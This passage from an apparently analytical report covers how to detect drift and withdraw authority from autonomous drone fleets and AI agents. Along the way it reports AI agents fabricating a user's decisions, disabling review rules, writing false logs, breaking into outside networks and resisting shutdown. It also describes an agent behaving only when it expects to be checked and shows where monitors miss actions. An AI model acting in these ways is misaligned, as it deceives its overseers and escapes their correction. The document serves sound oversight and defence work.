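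The third step distinguishes four kinds of unsafe order. The right-hand column applies them to the invented fleet.

| How an order can be unsafe | In the chat-monitoring case | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Staff leave a failing agent in service | The ministry does not notice the redrawn box |
| Giving it causes harm | An unnecessary update creates new errors | The brigade tells the drones to ignore a target that is real |
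| It comes at the wrong time | Staff withdraw the agent too late | The drones have already shared the photographs |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | Staff return the agent to service before it is safe | A one-day exception runs until day 30 |

In one scenario, the agent finds patterns that predict bomb threats better than the agency's list of words, and stops relying on the list. Staff notice that it has missed some listed words and force it to flag them. If the agent complies, its correction ratio rises to 1 and its Control Quality Score may rise too, even though the agency becomes more likely to miss a bomb.

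In another scenario, the agent can predict which chats staff will check from how they choose their samples. It follows its instructions in those chats but ignores them in the rest. A high score on the samples would not show how the agent behaves in unchecked chats. The agency could reduce this risk by choosing samples at random after the agent has finished its work, and by checking whether the agent flagged threats the agency learned about from other sources.

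A commander cannot use STPA to tell whether control has improved or worsened in the last ten minutes, and it does not guarantee a complete list of the ways control can fail. The chat-monitoring study also leaves out the managers and regulators above the staff, so it would not show whether a ministry can correct its own brigade. STPA is most useful for choosing what to measure. An analyst who had worked through the junction case would know to count what the photographs show as well as what the taskings are called.

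### Trials in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the Control Quality Score, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. The nearest equivalent with people in the loop is a driving study. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car steered itself, but in every automated trial it failed to detect a motorcyclist, gave no warning, and would have hit them if the driver had not intervened.

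In some trials the driver and the automation turned the wheel together, and in others the automation gave way when the driver pushed hard enough. After each trial, drivers rated statements such as "the automated vehicle understood my intentions" from 1 to 10. The more the driver's and the automation's steering conflicted, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. Force on a steering wheel is much easier to measure than how much two meanings differ.

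The drivers were all aged 23 to 36 and from one university community, and George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary. But their design would suit a drone fleet. An armed force could put crews in a simulator, introduce faults without telling them, and record which of the six measures fell before the crews lost the ability to redirect the drones.

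## Detecting drift in the records of a whole fleet

The Control Quality Score describes how a fleet is responding at one moment. A fleet can also drift over weeks without correction, through hundreds of taskings that each look ordinary. To detect this, the authorising body has to compare what its machines and operators did with what it had permitted, and decide when a run of bad results is more than chance. Some Pentagon officials in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would do this for their projects.

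### What the records must contain

The table shows what a reviewer needs to know about one tasking. The example is from day 12 in the hypothetical fleet, two days after the brigade staff redraw the box.

| Record | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Order in force | The ministry's order, and the brigade's boundary as redrawn on day 10 | The reviewer cannot tell the new box from the original |
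| Model, software version and settings | Versions of the planning and image models, threshold of 0.9 | Nobody can link a change in behaviour to an update |
| Inputs | The tasking message, sensor data and anything else the agent read | A planted instruction looks like a misread order |
| Action | Flight path, time, photographs taken, messages sent | The reviewer has only the agent's own summary |
| Approver | Who approved the tasking, when they first saw it and when they approved it | Nobody can find out who widened the permission |
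| Outcome | What the photographs show and who received them | A junction renamed "the eastern approach" passes as a new place |

Software outside the agent should fill in the approver's name. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a review of 8,600 real coding sessions by the AI research laboratory Transluce, describes an agent that was supposed to interview a user about a project. Its tool for asking questions failed and returned 16 empty answers. The agent then made up the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final.

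The records must also include every change to the settings, because a daily snapshot can miss one. In another of Transluce's cases, an agent turned off the rule requiring a reviewer to approve its code, merged the code and immediately turned the rule back on. A technician could similarly widen the fleet's box for an hour, and that evening's snapshot would show the correct settings.

The Pentagon's September instruction already requires software developers to record their models, versions and, according to MeriTalk, significant datasets. Records for a fielded fleet would also need to include orders and approvals.

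The brigade, the contractor and the vendor each hold some of these records. Unless all three use the same tasking numbers and synchronised clocks, a reviewer can only guess which order goes with which flight. The problem also appears in NIST (2026), a US government review of how organisations monitor AI after deployment, which drew on three workshops and a literature review. *NIST*, the consultancy iason's summary of the review, lists fragmented logs among the main difficulties, along with detecting drift and finding reliable facts to check a system against.

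### A baseline from the ministry's limits

Many monitoring systems learn what is normal from past behaviour and raise an alarm when that behaviour changes. If the ministry installed such a system on day 20, it would learn that sending 15 percent of taskings to the road junction is normal, and it would raise an alarm when the ministry restored the original box.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar problem in long conversations with AI models. Performance began to decline at the first turn, so the period meant to define normal behaviour already included the decline.

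Continually updating the baseline can hide slow drift. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that drift detectors most often compare new results with the average of all results so far, which moves as the system drifts. If the fleet's out-of-scope rate rose by half a percentage point each month, it would go from 2 percent in January to 7.5 percent in December without any month looking very different from the one before.

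The authorising body should therefore set the baseline. This agrees with the safety engineering approach in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, which treats a system as out of control whenever it is outside the bounds set for it, however long it has been there. The ministry has to decide which actions are out of scope and what rate of honest error it will tolerate. A trial might show that 2 percent is achievable in normal wind, but the ministry still has to decide whether to accept that figure.

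*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that fixed baselines may be inadequate when agents learn or people adapt to them. Winter storms might also raise the fleet's rate of honest errors to 3 percent and set off repeated alarms. The ministry can then raise the tolerated rate in writing, which leaves a record that an automatic update would not.

### The cumulative sum chart

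If 2 percent of a healthy fleet's taskings are out of scope, a day with 200 taskings will have 4 on average, but about one day in 20 will have 8 or more by chance. An alarm set at 8 would go off about every three weeks even without drift, and could still miss a smaller, lasting increase.

In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page published a better method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence over time. Factories use it for quality control, and *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes researchers using it to watch for changes in the X-rays and other images that medical AI receives.

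The ministry first chooses p₀, the out-of-scope rate it tolerates, and p₁, a rate it wants to catch. After each reviewed tasking, software updates a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + x)

x = ln(p₁ ÷ p₀) if the tasking was out of scope

x = ln((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)) if it was in scope

An alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold, h. Suppose p₀ is 0.02, p₁ is 0.06 and h is 5. An out-of-scope tasking is three times as likely at a rate of 6 percent as at 2 percent, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to S. An in-scope tasking is slightly less likely at 6 percent, so it subtracts about 0.042. About 26 in-scope taskings cancel one out-of-scope tasking. If S starts at zero, five out-of-scope taskings will set off the alarm as long as no more than 11 in-scope ones in total come between them.

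The total, S, never falls below zero, so a run of good behaviour can't delay the detection of later drift. Without that floor, ten normal days would bring S down to about −38, and if the fleet then drifted to 6 percent, S would take an extra week to get back to zero.

On average, S rises by 0.0267 per tasking when the rate is 6 percent and would fall by 0.0189 per tasking at 2 percent if there were no floor. Standard approximations then give the average waiting times:

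taskings until detection ≈ (h + e⁻ʰ − 1) ÷ 0.0267 ≈ 150

taskings between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) ÷ 0.0189 ≈ 7,500

| Threshold h | Taskings reviewed per day | Average time to detect a rise to 6 percent | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 (all) | 18 hours | 38 days |
| 5 | 20 (one in ten) | 7.5 days | 377 days |
| 3 | 20 (one in ten) | 3.8 days | 43 days |

The fleet makes about 9 out-of-scope flights before the alarm if reviewers check every flight, and about 90 if they check one in ten. A ministry that can check only one in ten should lower the threshold to 3, because it can tolerate more than the current one false alarm a year.

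These figures assume that taskings are independent. A gust of wind that blows five drones out of the box at once would set off the alarm by itself, so reviewers should count it as one event. The true waiting times are also somewhat longer than these approximations, because S rises in jumps of 1.10 and usually overshoots the threshold.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers label flights correctly. If they compare each flight with the ministry's order, the redrawn box raises the out-of-scope rate to 17 percent, and the alarm sounds after a little over 30 taskings, or about four hours. If they use the brigade's latest order, the rate does not rise, so the chart cannot detect the change.

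Tests on real data are less encouraging than the formulas. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to watch for growing unfairness towards poorer patients in models that predict health risks. Across 48 runs, raising the threshold reduced false alarms but made CUSUM detect changes later or miss them, and it missed some changes at every threshold. The average delay left out the runs in which CUSUM missed the change, so it made detection look faster than it was.

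In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, researchers tuned a CUSUM chart on one model and applied it unchanged to two others. Within 33 turns, it caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with the first of these and 1 of 18 with the second. The chart tracked scores of conversation quality, which is harder to judge than whether a drone left its assigned area. But the result is still a good reason to retest a chart whenever the vendor replaces the model.

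### One bad drone among 40

If 39 drones stay at 2 percent and the last one drifts to 20 percent, the rate for the whole fleet rises only to 2.45 percent. At that rate, S still tends to fall, so the alarm sounds only after an unlucky run of bad taskings. The wait is about 2,760 taskings. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses this kind of chart to decide when AI agents should discard stored memories, disputes an earlier claim that the wait in such a case is infinite.

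A separate chart for each drone, with the same settings, finds the bad one sooner but is slow to notice a small change that affects them all:

| What happens | Chart for the whole fleet | Chart for one affected drone |
|---|---|---|
| One drone rises to 20 percent | About 14 days | About 5 days |
| All 40 drones rise to 6 percent | 18 hours | 30 days, though the first of the 40 charts would sound sooner |

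The ministry therefore needs both kinds. Each drone flies only five taskings a day, so its chart gives a false alarm about once every four years, and the 40 charts together give one about every 38 days. Drift can also come from a software tool or a change of policy, so the ministry might also add charts for each software version and each shift of operators, although every additional chart adds false alarms.

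CUSUM charts are unsuitable for detecting rare, grave acts. An out-of-scope photograph of an empty field adds 1.10 to the total, as does an out-of-scope message that sends artillery fire onto a village, and neither would set off the alarm alone. A person should review every action of certain kinds, such as sending coordinates to the battery, photographing faces or giving pictures to another country. In a survey by Mittal and colleagues, users rated failures they had already experienced as easier to notice, so showing reviewers examples of past failures might help.

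### Who chooses the sample

If the ministry reviews one tasking in ten, the choice of taskings matters as much as the number. Suppose drift has raised the share of out-of-scope taskings to 6 percent, or 12 of the day's 200. A contractor who chooses the 20 for review can take them all from the 188 that are in scope. The staff might do this without meaning to deceive, by sending the taskings with the clearest photographs.

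A random sample of 20 still has a nearly 30 percent chance of including no bad tasking on a given day. Over a week of daily samples, that chance falls below 1 in 5,000. Like the agency that monitors chats, the ministry should draw the sample itself after the work is done, and it will need a contractual right to a complete, numbered list of flights.

### Records that nobody can quietly change

The contractor usually stores the flight logs and may have a reason to make them look better. A tamper-evident log uses hashes, short strings of characters that software calculates from a file, to reveal later changes. Changing one digit in the file produces a different hash. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits the entry for a flight on day 10, its hash will no longer match the one in the next entry.

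A contractor who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash. To guard against this, the system can send the ministry the latest hash every hour, and the ministry can check that the log still produces it. Numbering the entries exposes deletions.

A tamper-evident log protects false entries as well as true ones. It would have preserved the falsehoods that OpenAI's agents put in their own records during the Hugging Face incident. Transluce also found agents writing entries in logs that only independent agents were allowed to edit. The software that records a drone's actions should therefore run separately from the agent that plans them.

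An unaltered log can still be wrong. If an enemy feeds a drone false position signals, the drone may record a flight inside the box while it photographs a village outside it. Reviewers need independent ground truth, meaning evidence from outside the system they are checking. They could compare a random selection of flights with radar tracks or match landmarks in the photographs to a recent satellite image. A reviewer who checked the strike on the girls' school in Iran against the same outdated database would have found nothing wrong.

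Jamming leaves a different gap in the records. Suppose the fleet loses contact during 30 of the day's 200 taskings, and reviewers find 4 out-of-scope taskings among the other 170. The day's true rate of out-of-scope taskings could be anything from 2 percent, if all 30 missing taskings were in scope, to 17 percent, if none were. It is risky to assume that the missing taskings resemble the rest, because jamming is worst near the enemy, where conditions are least familiar.

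Drones should store their logs on board and send them when contact returns. Software can then put the entries in the order the flights took place and recalculate the chart. If a drone never comes back, its taskings should stay marked as unknown, because counting them as in scope would lower the total and delay an alarm.

### What approvals reveal

The way people supervise a fleet can change even if the machines do not. Two easily measured signs are how long officers take to approve a tasking and how often they overrule the machine.

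An officer who catches all 4 bad taskings in 200 has an override rate of 2 percent. If the rate falls to 0.5 percent, either the machine has improved or the officer is checking less carefully. If independent reviews still find 2 percent of proposed taskings out of scope, the officer is approving three in every four bad ones. Approval times also help detect careless checking, especially the share of approvals made too quickly for anyone to have opened the photograph. A fall in the average approval time alone may only mean that the officer has gained experience.

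In civilian software, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 percent, although the two figures may not cover the same users.

Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than usual because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for replacing approval requests with its own software. Still, an officer in the hypothetical fleet approves 200 taskings a day,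 four times the 50 requests after which only about 5 percent of testers blocked the command.

The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented for approval. An officer might likewise pay more attention to one flight plan for the day than to 200 separate taskings, but software would then have to check the taskings against the plan.

Standing permissions can hide a change in approvals. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking for approval, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. An approval rate does not include those commands, since nobody is asked about them. A ministry should therefore count the standing permissions in its fleet as well as the approvals.

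Approval records will also be less informative if machines start to act first. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI initiates the actions, an operator who agrees with an action would produce the same record as one who has left the room. To tell them apart, the log would have to show what the operator had on screen and when they last responded to something.

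### How well automated monitors work

Because human reviewers tire, developers increasingly use AI to review AI. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks commands before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence whether it approves a command.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower check then reviews what the filter flagged. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what a user wanted:

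| | Harmless actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With only 52 cases, the true figure for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It might, for instance, treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. It could easily make the same mistake with the brigade's one-day permission to watch the junction.

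*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions, partly because it lets agents edit files within a project without a check, so 36.8 percent of all actions never reached the classifier. A monitor that checked only a drone's flight commands could similarly miss an agent that edited the map.

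Of the 160 actions it examined, the classifier flagged about 30 percent of the dangerous ones and 32 percent of the harmless ones, so its flags were no better than chance. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard, ambiguous cases and do not claim to contradict Anthropic's figures, but military orders are often ambiguous in the same way.

This difference affects how well a chart based on automated labels can detect drift. With Anthropic's error rates, a rise from 2 to 6 percent in the fleet would appear on the chart as a rise from 2.05 to 5.4 percent, and detection would take about 190 taskings instead of 150. With the error rates for ambiguous tasks, the classifier would flag about 32 percent of taskings both before and after the change, so the chart would show no drift.

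Reviewing each step alone can also miss harm that builds up gradually, such as the fleet's 900 pictures of one village. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compared monitors on this kind of problem:

| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for dangerous commands | 44.7% | – |
| AI judge that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI judge that also sees recent steps | 57.9% | 47.1% |
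| Statistical model of how a run develops | 94.7% | 11.8% |

The statistical model also gave 3.7 steps of warning on average. Its advantage is large, but the test probably included only about 38 violations, judging by its confidence intervals. Operators would also need examples from their own fleet to train such a model.

Other studies estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Transluce had one AI model judge each coding session and another argue that the agent had done nothing wrong. Transluce found severe cases of agents weakening the review of their own work in 1.9 percent of sessions in a public dataset. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, so the rate depends heavily on whose sessions are in the data.

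SecurityBrief New Zealand reports a much lower rate at OpenAI. Over five months, a monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal coding runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or at most one in about 10,000 runs. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and the monitor raised no alerts at the highest level. OpenAI and Transluce defined misbehaviour differently, so the lower rate does not show that OpenAI's agents behaved better.

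Omissions are harder to catch. Transluce found that a judge had to read a whole session to notice that an agent had skipped a required review. A drone that never visits a bridge it was told to watch takes no out-of-scope action, so d(t) stays the same. To catch the omission, reviewers would have to compare the flights with a list of what the fleet should have done.

OpenAI says its monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately. This is useful evidence, but it doesn't cover incidents that both the monitor and the employees missed. Testers can check for such misses by planting violations in the records. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding records to test the classifier in auto mode, and its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. A ministry could plant forged out-of-scope taskings in its fleet's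 logs and count how many the monitor finds.

Automated monitors may be most useful for deciding what people should read. If the fast filter's error rates held for the fleet, it would flag about 20 taskings a day, including nearly all of the 4 bad ones. Reviewing 20 random taskings a day would take the same time but find a bad one only about every two or three days. The ministry would still need some random reviews to find what the filter missed.

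## How authority is withdrawn from machines in the field

Withdrawing authority from a machine takes four steps, and an alarm on the ministry's chart helps only with the first. Someone has to detect the problem, someone with the right to act has to decide on a halt, the order has to reach the machine, and the machine has to execute it.

Any of the four can fail while the others work. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI detected agents scanning the company's internal network. Responders traced the activity to a security test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's technical report. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

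Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This sets a deadline for the whole withdrawal sequence without specifying a length of time. Operators might have a day to stop a drone that photographs the wrong road junction, but they have only seconds to stop an armed drone diving at a bus.

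### Stop commands and flight termination

A stop command is a radio order to abandon a task, after which a drone usually flies home or circles. An enemy could also try to send one, so the drone should accept only commands with a valid cryptographic signature. The crew then needs both a working radio and a working key to stop the drone.

The crew also needs to know whether the order arrived. A US Air Force accident report describes a Predator crew who lost contact with the drone, switched to another control position and regained contact. About five seconds later, the return signal failed again. The drone could still receive commands, but the crew believed it had lost both links and was flying its emergency route. The throttle at the new position was set to idle, so the Predator descended until it hit the ground.

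Flight termination is a more drastic method, in which a separate device cuts the engine, opens a parachute or sets off a charge. Because the device has its own receiver and battery, it can work when the autopilot has failed or an AI agent has ignored an order. It still needs a radio signal, and a forged signal could destroy a working aircraft. It can also act slowly. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control in April 2023, about 40 seconds passed between the destruct command and the break-up, by Elon Musk's account. Falling wreckage is acceptable over a test range but much harder to justify over a town.

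The last resort is to shoot the drone down. In 2009 the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper, a large drone, over Afghanistan. As it was about to leave the country's airspace, a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An air force could hardly do this for 40 small drones.

### Limits that need no message

Engineers can load limits of area and time before launch, and the machine then enforces them even under jamming. The idea dates back at least to the 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines, which banned floating contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. A 1996 protocol on landmines added maximum failure rates. At least 90 percent of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120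 days. Directive 3000.09 sets no such figure for testing an autonomous weapon's time and area limits.

Limits on where and how long a drone may operate can fail if it has the wrong position or time. An enemy who broadcasts false satellite-navigation signals can make a drone register that it is inside its authorized area when it is outside. These signals also carry the time, so a drone should track its time limit with an internal timer that the signals cannot set back. If the brigade has redrawn the authorized area, the drone will enforce the new boundary.

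### When the link fails

Lost-link behaviour takes over when contact ends. Typically the drone follows emergency waypoints to a safe place, circles there and tries to reconnect. It can go wrong in several ways:

- **The route is out of date.** One crew often flies a Reaper's mission and another lands it, and each loads its own emergency route. In a case that the US Air Force investigated, the landing crew could not send its route after the handover, so the Reaper flew the mission crew's old one, away from the airfield and with its transmitters off. It did not have the fuel to finish the route, and it crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the first loss of signal.
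- **The route assumes a healthy aircraft.** A US border-patrol Predator B crashed in Arizona in April 2006 instead of flying to its holding point, as Flightglobal's Graham Warwick reported at the time. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the pilot had accidentally shut off the fuel while changing consoles.
- **The software ignores the route.** In 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost contact in Maryland and should have turned back. A software fault kept it flying for 23 miles, into restricted airspace near Washington, before operators regained control.
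- **The logic takes over at a bad moment.** Another Reaper had just touched down when its ground station lost the uplink, and its lost-link software began setting the engine by itself. The US Air Force put the loss at $21.5 million.

Sometimes nobody learns what a machine did after it lost contact. In September 2017, a Predator drone lost the link to its operators. Neither radar controllers nor a fighter crew could detect it with certainty near its emergency route, and the US Air Force had not found the wreckage when its investigation ended.

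All of these cases are accidents. Drones that lose contact and return safely do not get an accident report, so the cases show how lost-link behaviour fails but give little evidence of how often. Delegated authority can become outdated in the same way as the stale route, because a machine that loses contact acts on the last authority it received, even if someone has since changed it.

### Calling off a munition in flight

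A loitering munition circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into the target. Some models allow a wave-off, in which the operator cancels the dive and the munition climbs away. AeroVironment advertises this feature for its Switchblade. The feature matters legally because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

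An operator has little time to call off a munition once it is diving. Suppose it dives at 45 metres a second from 450 metres away, so it hits after ten seconds. The video reaches the operator half a second late, the operator needs two seconds to react, the command takes another half second to arrive, and the munition needs two seconds to pull up. The munition travels 225 metres in those five seconds. If a child steps into view when it is 200 metres away, the operator cannot abort the strike in time.

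Terrain or jamming often blocks a drone's radio in the last part of a dive. Manufacturers have responded with guidance that tracks a chosen target without a link, which makes a hit more likely but leaves the operator unable to call off the attack. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable instead, which an enemy cannot jam, so the operator keeps control unless the cable breaks.

### Weapons that need a code before use

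Under most of these methods, a machine has authority until someone withdraws it. A permissive action link, the coded lock on many US nuclear weapons, instead prevents the weapon from arming until someone enters the right code.

The locks on American nuclear weapons were a response to what American inspectors saw at allied bases around 1960. Foreign pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs, and the only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons assigned to NATO in 1962. Early versions took a three- or four-digit combination. Later ones take six or twelve digits and accept several codes, so that one transmission can unlock a chosen group of weapons, while other codes disable them or are used for training. Too many wrong attempts disable the weapon until it goes back to the factory.

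A jammed or missing message leaves the lock closed, so it cannot cause unauthorised use, but it can prevent use that the president has ordered. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires protection against "deliberate unauthorized use" and "denial of authorized use". Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because the weapon must always work on a valid order and never without one.

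The US military resisted locks on nuclear weapons for years. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the defense secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had none. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, wrote that the unlock code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denies. The Navy long kept its submarine missiles free of these locks because submarines are hard to reach. It relied instead on a launch needing several keys and the cooperation of much of the crew.

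A ministry could put a similar lock on armed drones and withhold the code until an operation begins. But a unit that expects jamming will ask for its codes early, and the lock does not close by itself once opened. US bombers on alert had their bombs unlocked before take-off, so the crews needed a separate code to release them.

### Revocation lists and leases

On a computer network, a machine proves its authority with a credential, a digitally signed file. The issuer can withdraw a credential early by adding it to a published revocation list, which everyone who relies on credentials is supposed to check before accepting one. The alternative is a lease, which lapses at a set time unless the issuer renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton proposed leases in 1989 for computers that keep copies of shared files. If a computer holding a copy dropped off the network, the server only had to wait for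 its lease to run out.

| | Revocation list | Lease |
|---|---|---|
| How the ministry withdraws authority | It sends every drone a new list | It stops renewing |
| What a drone does if it hears nothing | It carries on with the old list | It stops when the lease ends |
| What happens if the ministry's own computers fail | Nothing changes | Healthy drones stop too |
| What the drone needs | The latest list | A reliable clock |

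Web browsers show how revocation lists can fail. For years, most browsers accepted a website's certificate when they could not reach the list, because refusing would have blocked too many legitimate websites. Adam Langley, a Google engineer, compared this in 2012 to a seat belt that snaps in a crash, since an attacker who controls the connection can also block the check. The industry has been moving towards relying on expiry instead. In April 2025, browser makers and certificate issuers agreed to cut the maximum life of a website's certificate from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

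Leases have weaknesses too. A drone with a slow clock will keep operating after its lease expires. If a server renews every lease automatically, the leases protect only against lost contact, because a connected fleet can drift from its intended behavior for months with a valid lease. If the contractor's server renews the leases, the ministry cannot let one lapse without the contractor's help.

### How long a fleet stays outside control

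The time from the start of drift until the machines stop is roughly

T ≈ D + H + min(P, L)

D is the time to detect the drift, H is the time to decide, P is the time to deliver the stop order, and L is the time left on the lease. The formula uses the smaller of P and L because the machine stops when the order arrives or the lease expires, whichever comes first. It assumes that the machine then obeys immediately.

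Suppose the out-of-scope rate in the 40-drone fleet rises from 2 to 6 percent, or 12 taskings a day. The ministry takes two hours to decide, and the drones have six-hour leases, which they renew every few minutes while in contact. The detection times come from the CUSUM chart with a threshold of 5.

| Taskings reviewed | Contact with the drones | D | H | min(P, L) | Total | Out-of-scope taskings by then |
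|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Connected | 18 hours | 2 hours | About 0 | 20 hours | 10 |
| All | Cut off | 18 hours | 2 hours | Up to 6 hours | Up to 26 hours | 13 |
| One in ten | Connected | 180 hours | 2 hours | About 0 | 182 hours | 91 |
| One in ten | Cut off | 180 hours | 2 hours | Up to 6 hours | Up to 188 hours | 94 |

Most of the delay in withdrawing authority comes from detecting the drift. Cutting the lease to one hour would save at most five hours, while reviewing every tasking would save 162. A ministry that reviews one tasking in ten would still need about 91 hours to detect the drift, even with the chart's threshold lowered to 3.

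The cut-off cases assume the worst timing, with contact failing just as the ministry decides to withdraw authority. Drones that lose contact earlier will stop earlier, perhaps before anyone has noticed the drift. Without a lease, three days of jamming that began at the decision would extend the 20 hours to 92, if the drones had enough power to keep flying.

When the fleet's planning agent commits a single grave act, such as sending coordinates to the artillery battery without permission, and an alarm sounds within a minute, the two-hour decision accounts for almost all of the delay in a connected fleet. If the fleet is cut off, the lease can add another six hours. The ministry should let a duty officer immediately suspend the agent's ability to send coordinates and hold the longer discussion afterwards.

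### What jamming does to a leased fleet

Jamming that lasts longer than the lease grounds the fleet. Suppose an enemy jams the crossing once a day, for two hours on average. If the durations follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an episode lasts longer than a lease of L hours is e^(−L/2).

| Lease | Most it can add to the time outside control | Expected groundings in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
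| 1 hour | 1 hour | 18 |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 1.5 |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | Fewer than 0.1 |

If a fleet holds its authority on a six-hour lease, an enemy who learns the figure can jam renewal signals for seven hours and leave the fleet without authority to act. Commanders who have lost a fleet this way will press for longer leases, even if six hours first looked like a reasonable compromise.

Leases can differ in length by function. The fleet's permission to message the artillery might lapse after 30 minutes and its permission to photograph after 12 hours. Its permission to fly home and land should never lapse, because a drone without it would crash.

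### Which default is safest

For a surveillance drone, the safest default is usually to stop collecting data, return to base and land. A brigade using the drone to watch a crossing would lose its view, and people could die if the enemy attacked there unseen, but the drone itself is unlikely to hurt anyone. Over enemy territory, it may be better to erase the stored images too, although this destroys records that a reviewer would need.

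Withdrawing authority from an air-defence battery is harder because holding fire can also kill people. US doctrine gives a battery more freedom when it loses all contact with headquarters, making its commander fully responsible for its weapons and for engaging hostile targets. A lease would instead reduce the battery's freedom when contact is lost. The doctrine makes sense when missiles are on their way, but a battery without contact also has the poorest picture of friendly aircraft. One compromise is to let the crew keep firing at incoming missiles, with a person confirming each shot, and to hold fire against aircraft unless they attack. This compromise would not have saved the British Tornado shot down in 2003, because Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile.

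A munition in flight cannot stop. It can continue, turn towards empty ground, blow itself up or crash unarmed, and any of these may endanger someone below. If a person has already chosen a fixed target, such as a radar, continuing is often the least bad default, because the decision to attack came before the loss of contact. A munition still looking for a target should give up the search. A sentence in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 similarly barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets after losing communications. The Department of Defense left it out of the 2023 version. A weapon that selects new targets by itself now normally needs senior approval, but the explicit rule was easier for engineers to follow.

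### What a stopped software agent leaves behind

Unlike a drone, a software agent may be running in several places at once. If the ministry shuts down the fleet's planning agent in one place, copies may keep running elsewhere.

| What remains | In the invented fleet | How to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | A backup that the contractor started last week takes over the planning | Compare everything that is running with a register of approved agents |
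| Scheduled jobs | At 3 p.m. a job sends the drones back to the junction | Search for the agent's jobs and cancel them |
| Sub-agents | The agent that labels photographs keeps messaging the artillery | Cancel every permission that the planning agent passed on |
| Borrowed credentials | The agent had been using a lieutenant's login, which still works | Change the lieutenant's credentials too |

Some language models have interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests, so the means of stopping an agent should be out of its reach.

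In the spring of 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with co-authors including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies. It recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a register of those identities, regularly checking the register against the agents that are running, and refusing access to any agent not on it. Under the guidance, agents should not be able to change their own privileges. They should be able to delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry timer and a recorded chain of grants, and their credentials should expire when the job is done.

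The guidance also warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only when it starts and keep relying on that check after circumstances have changed. In one scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling tool that a customer-support agent uses. Because the agent still relies on the old approval, the attacker can reach functions that should have required a new check each time. The remedy is to have a central service check every request as it arrives.

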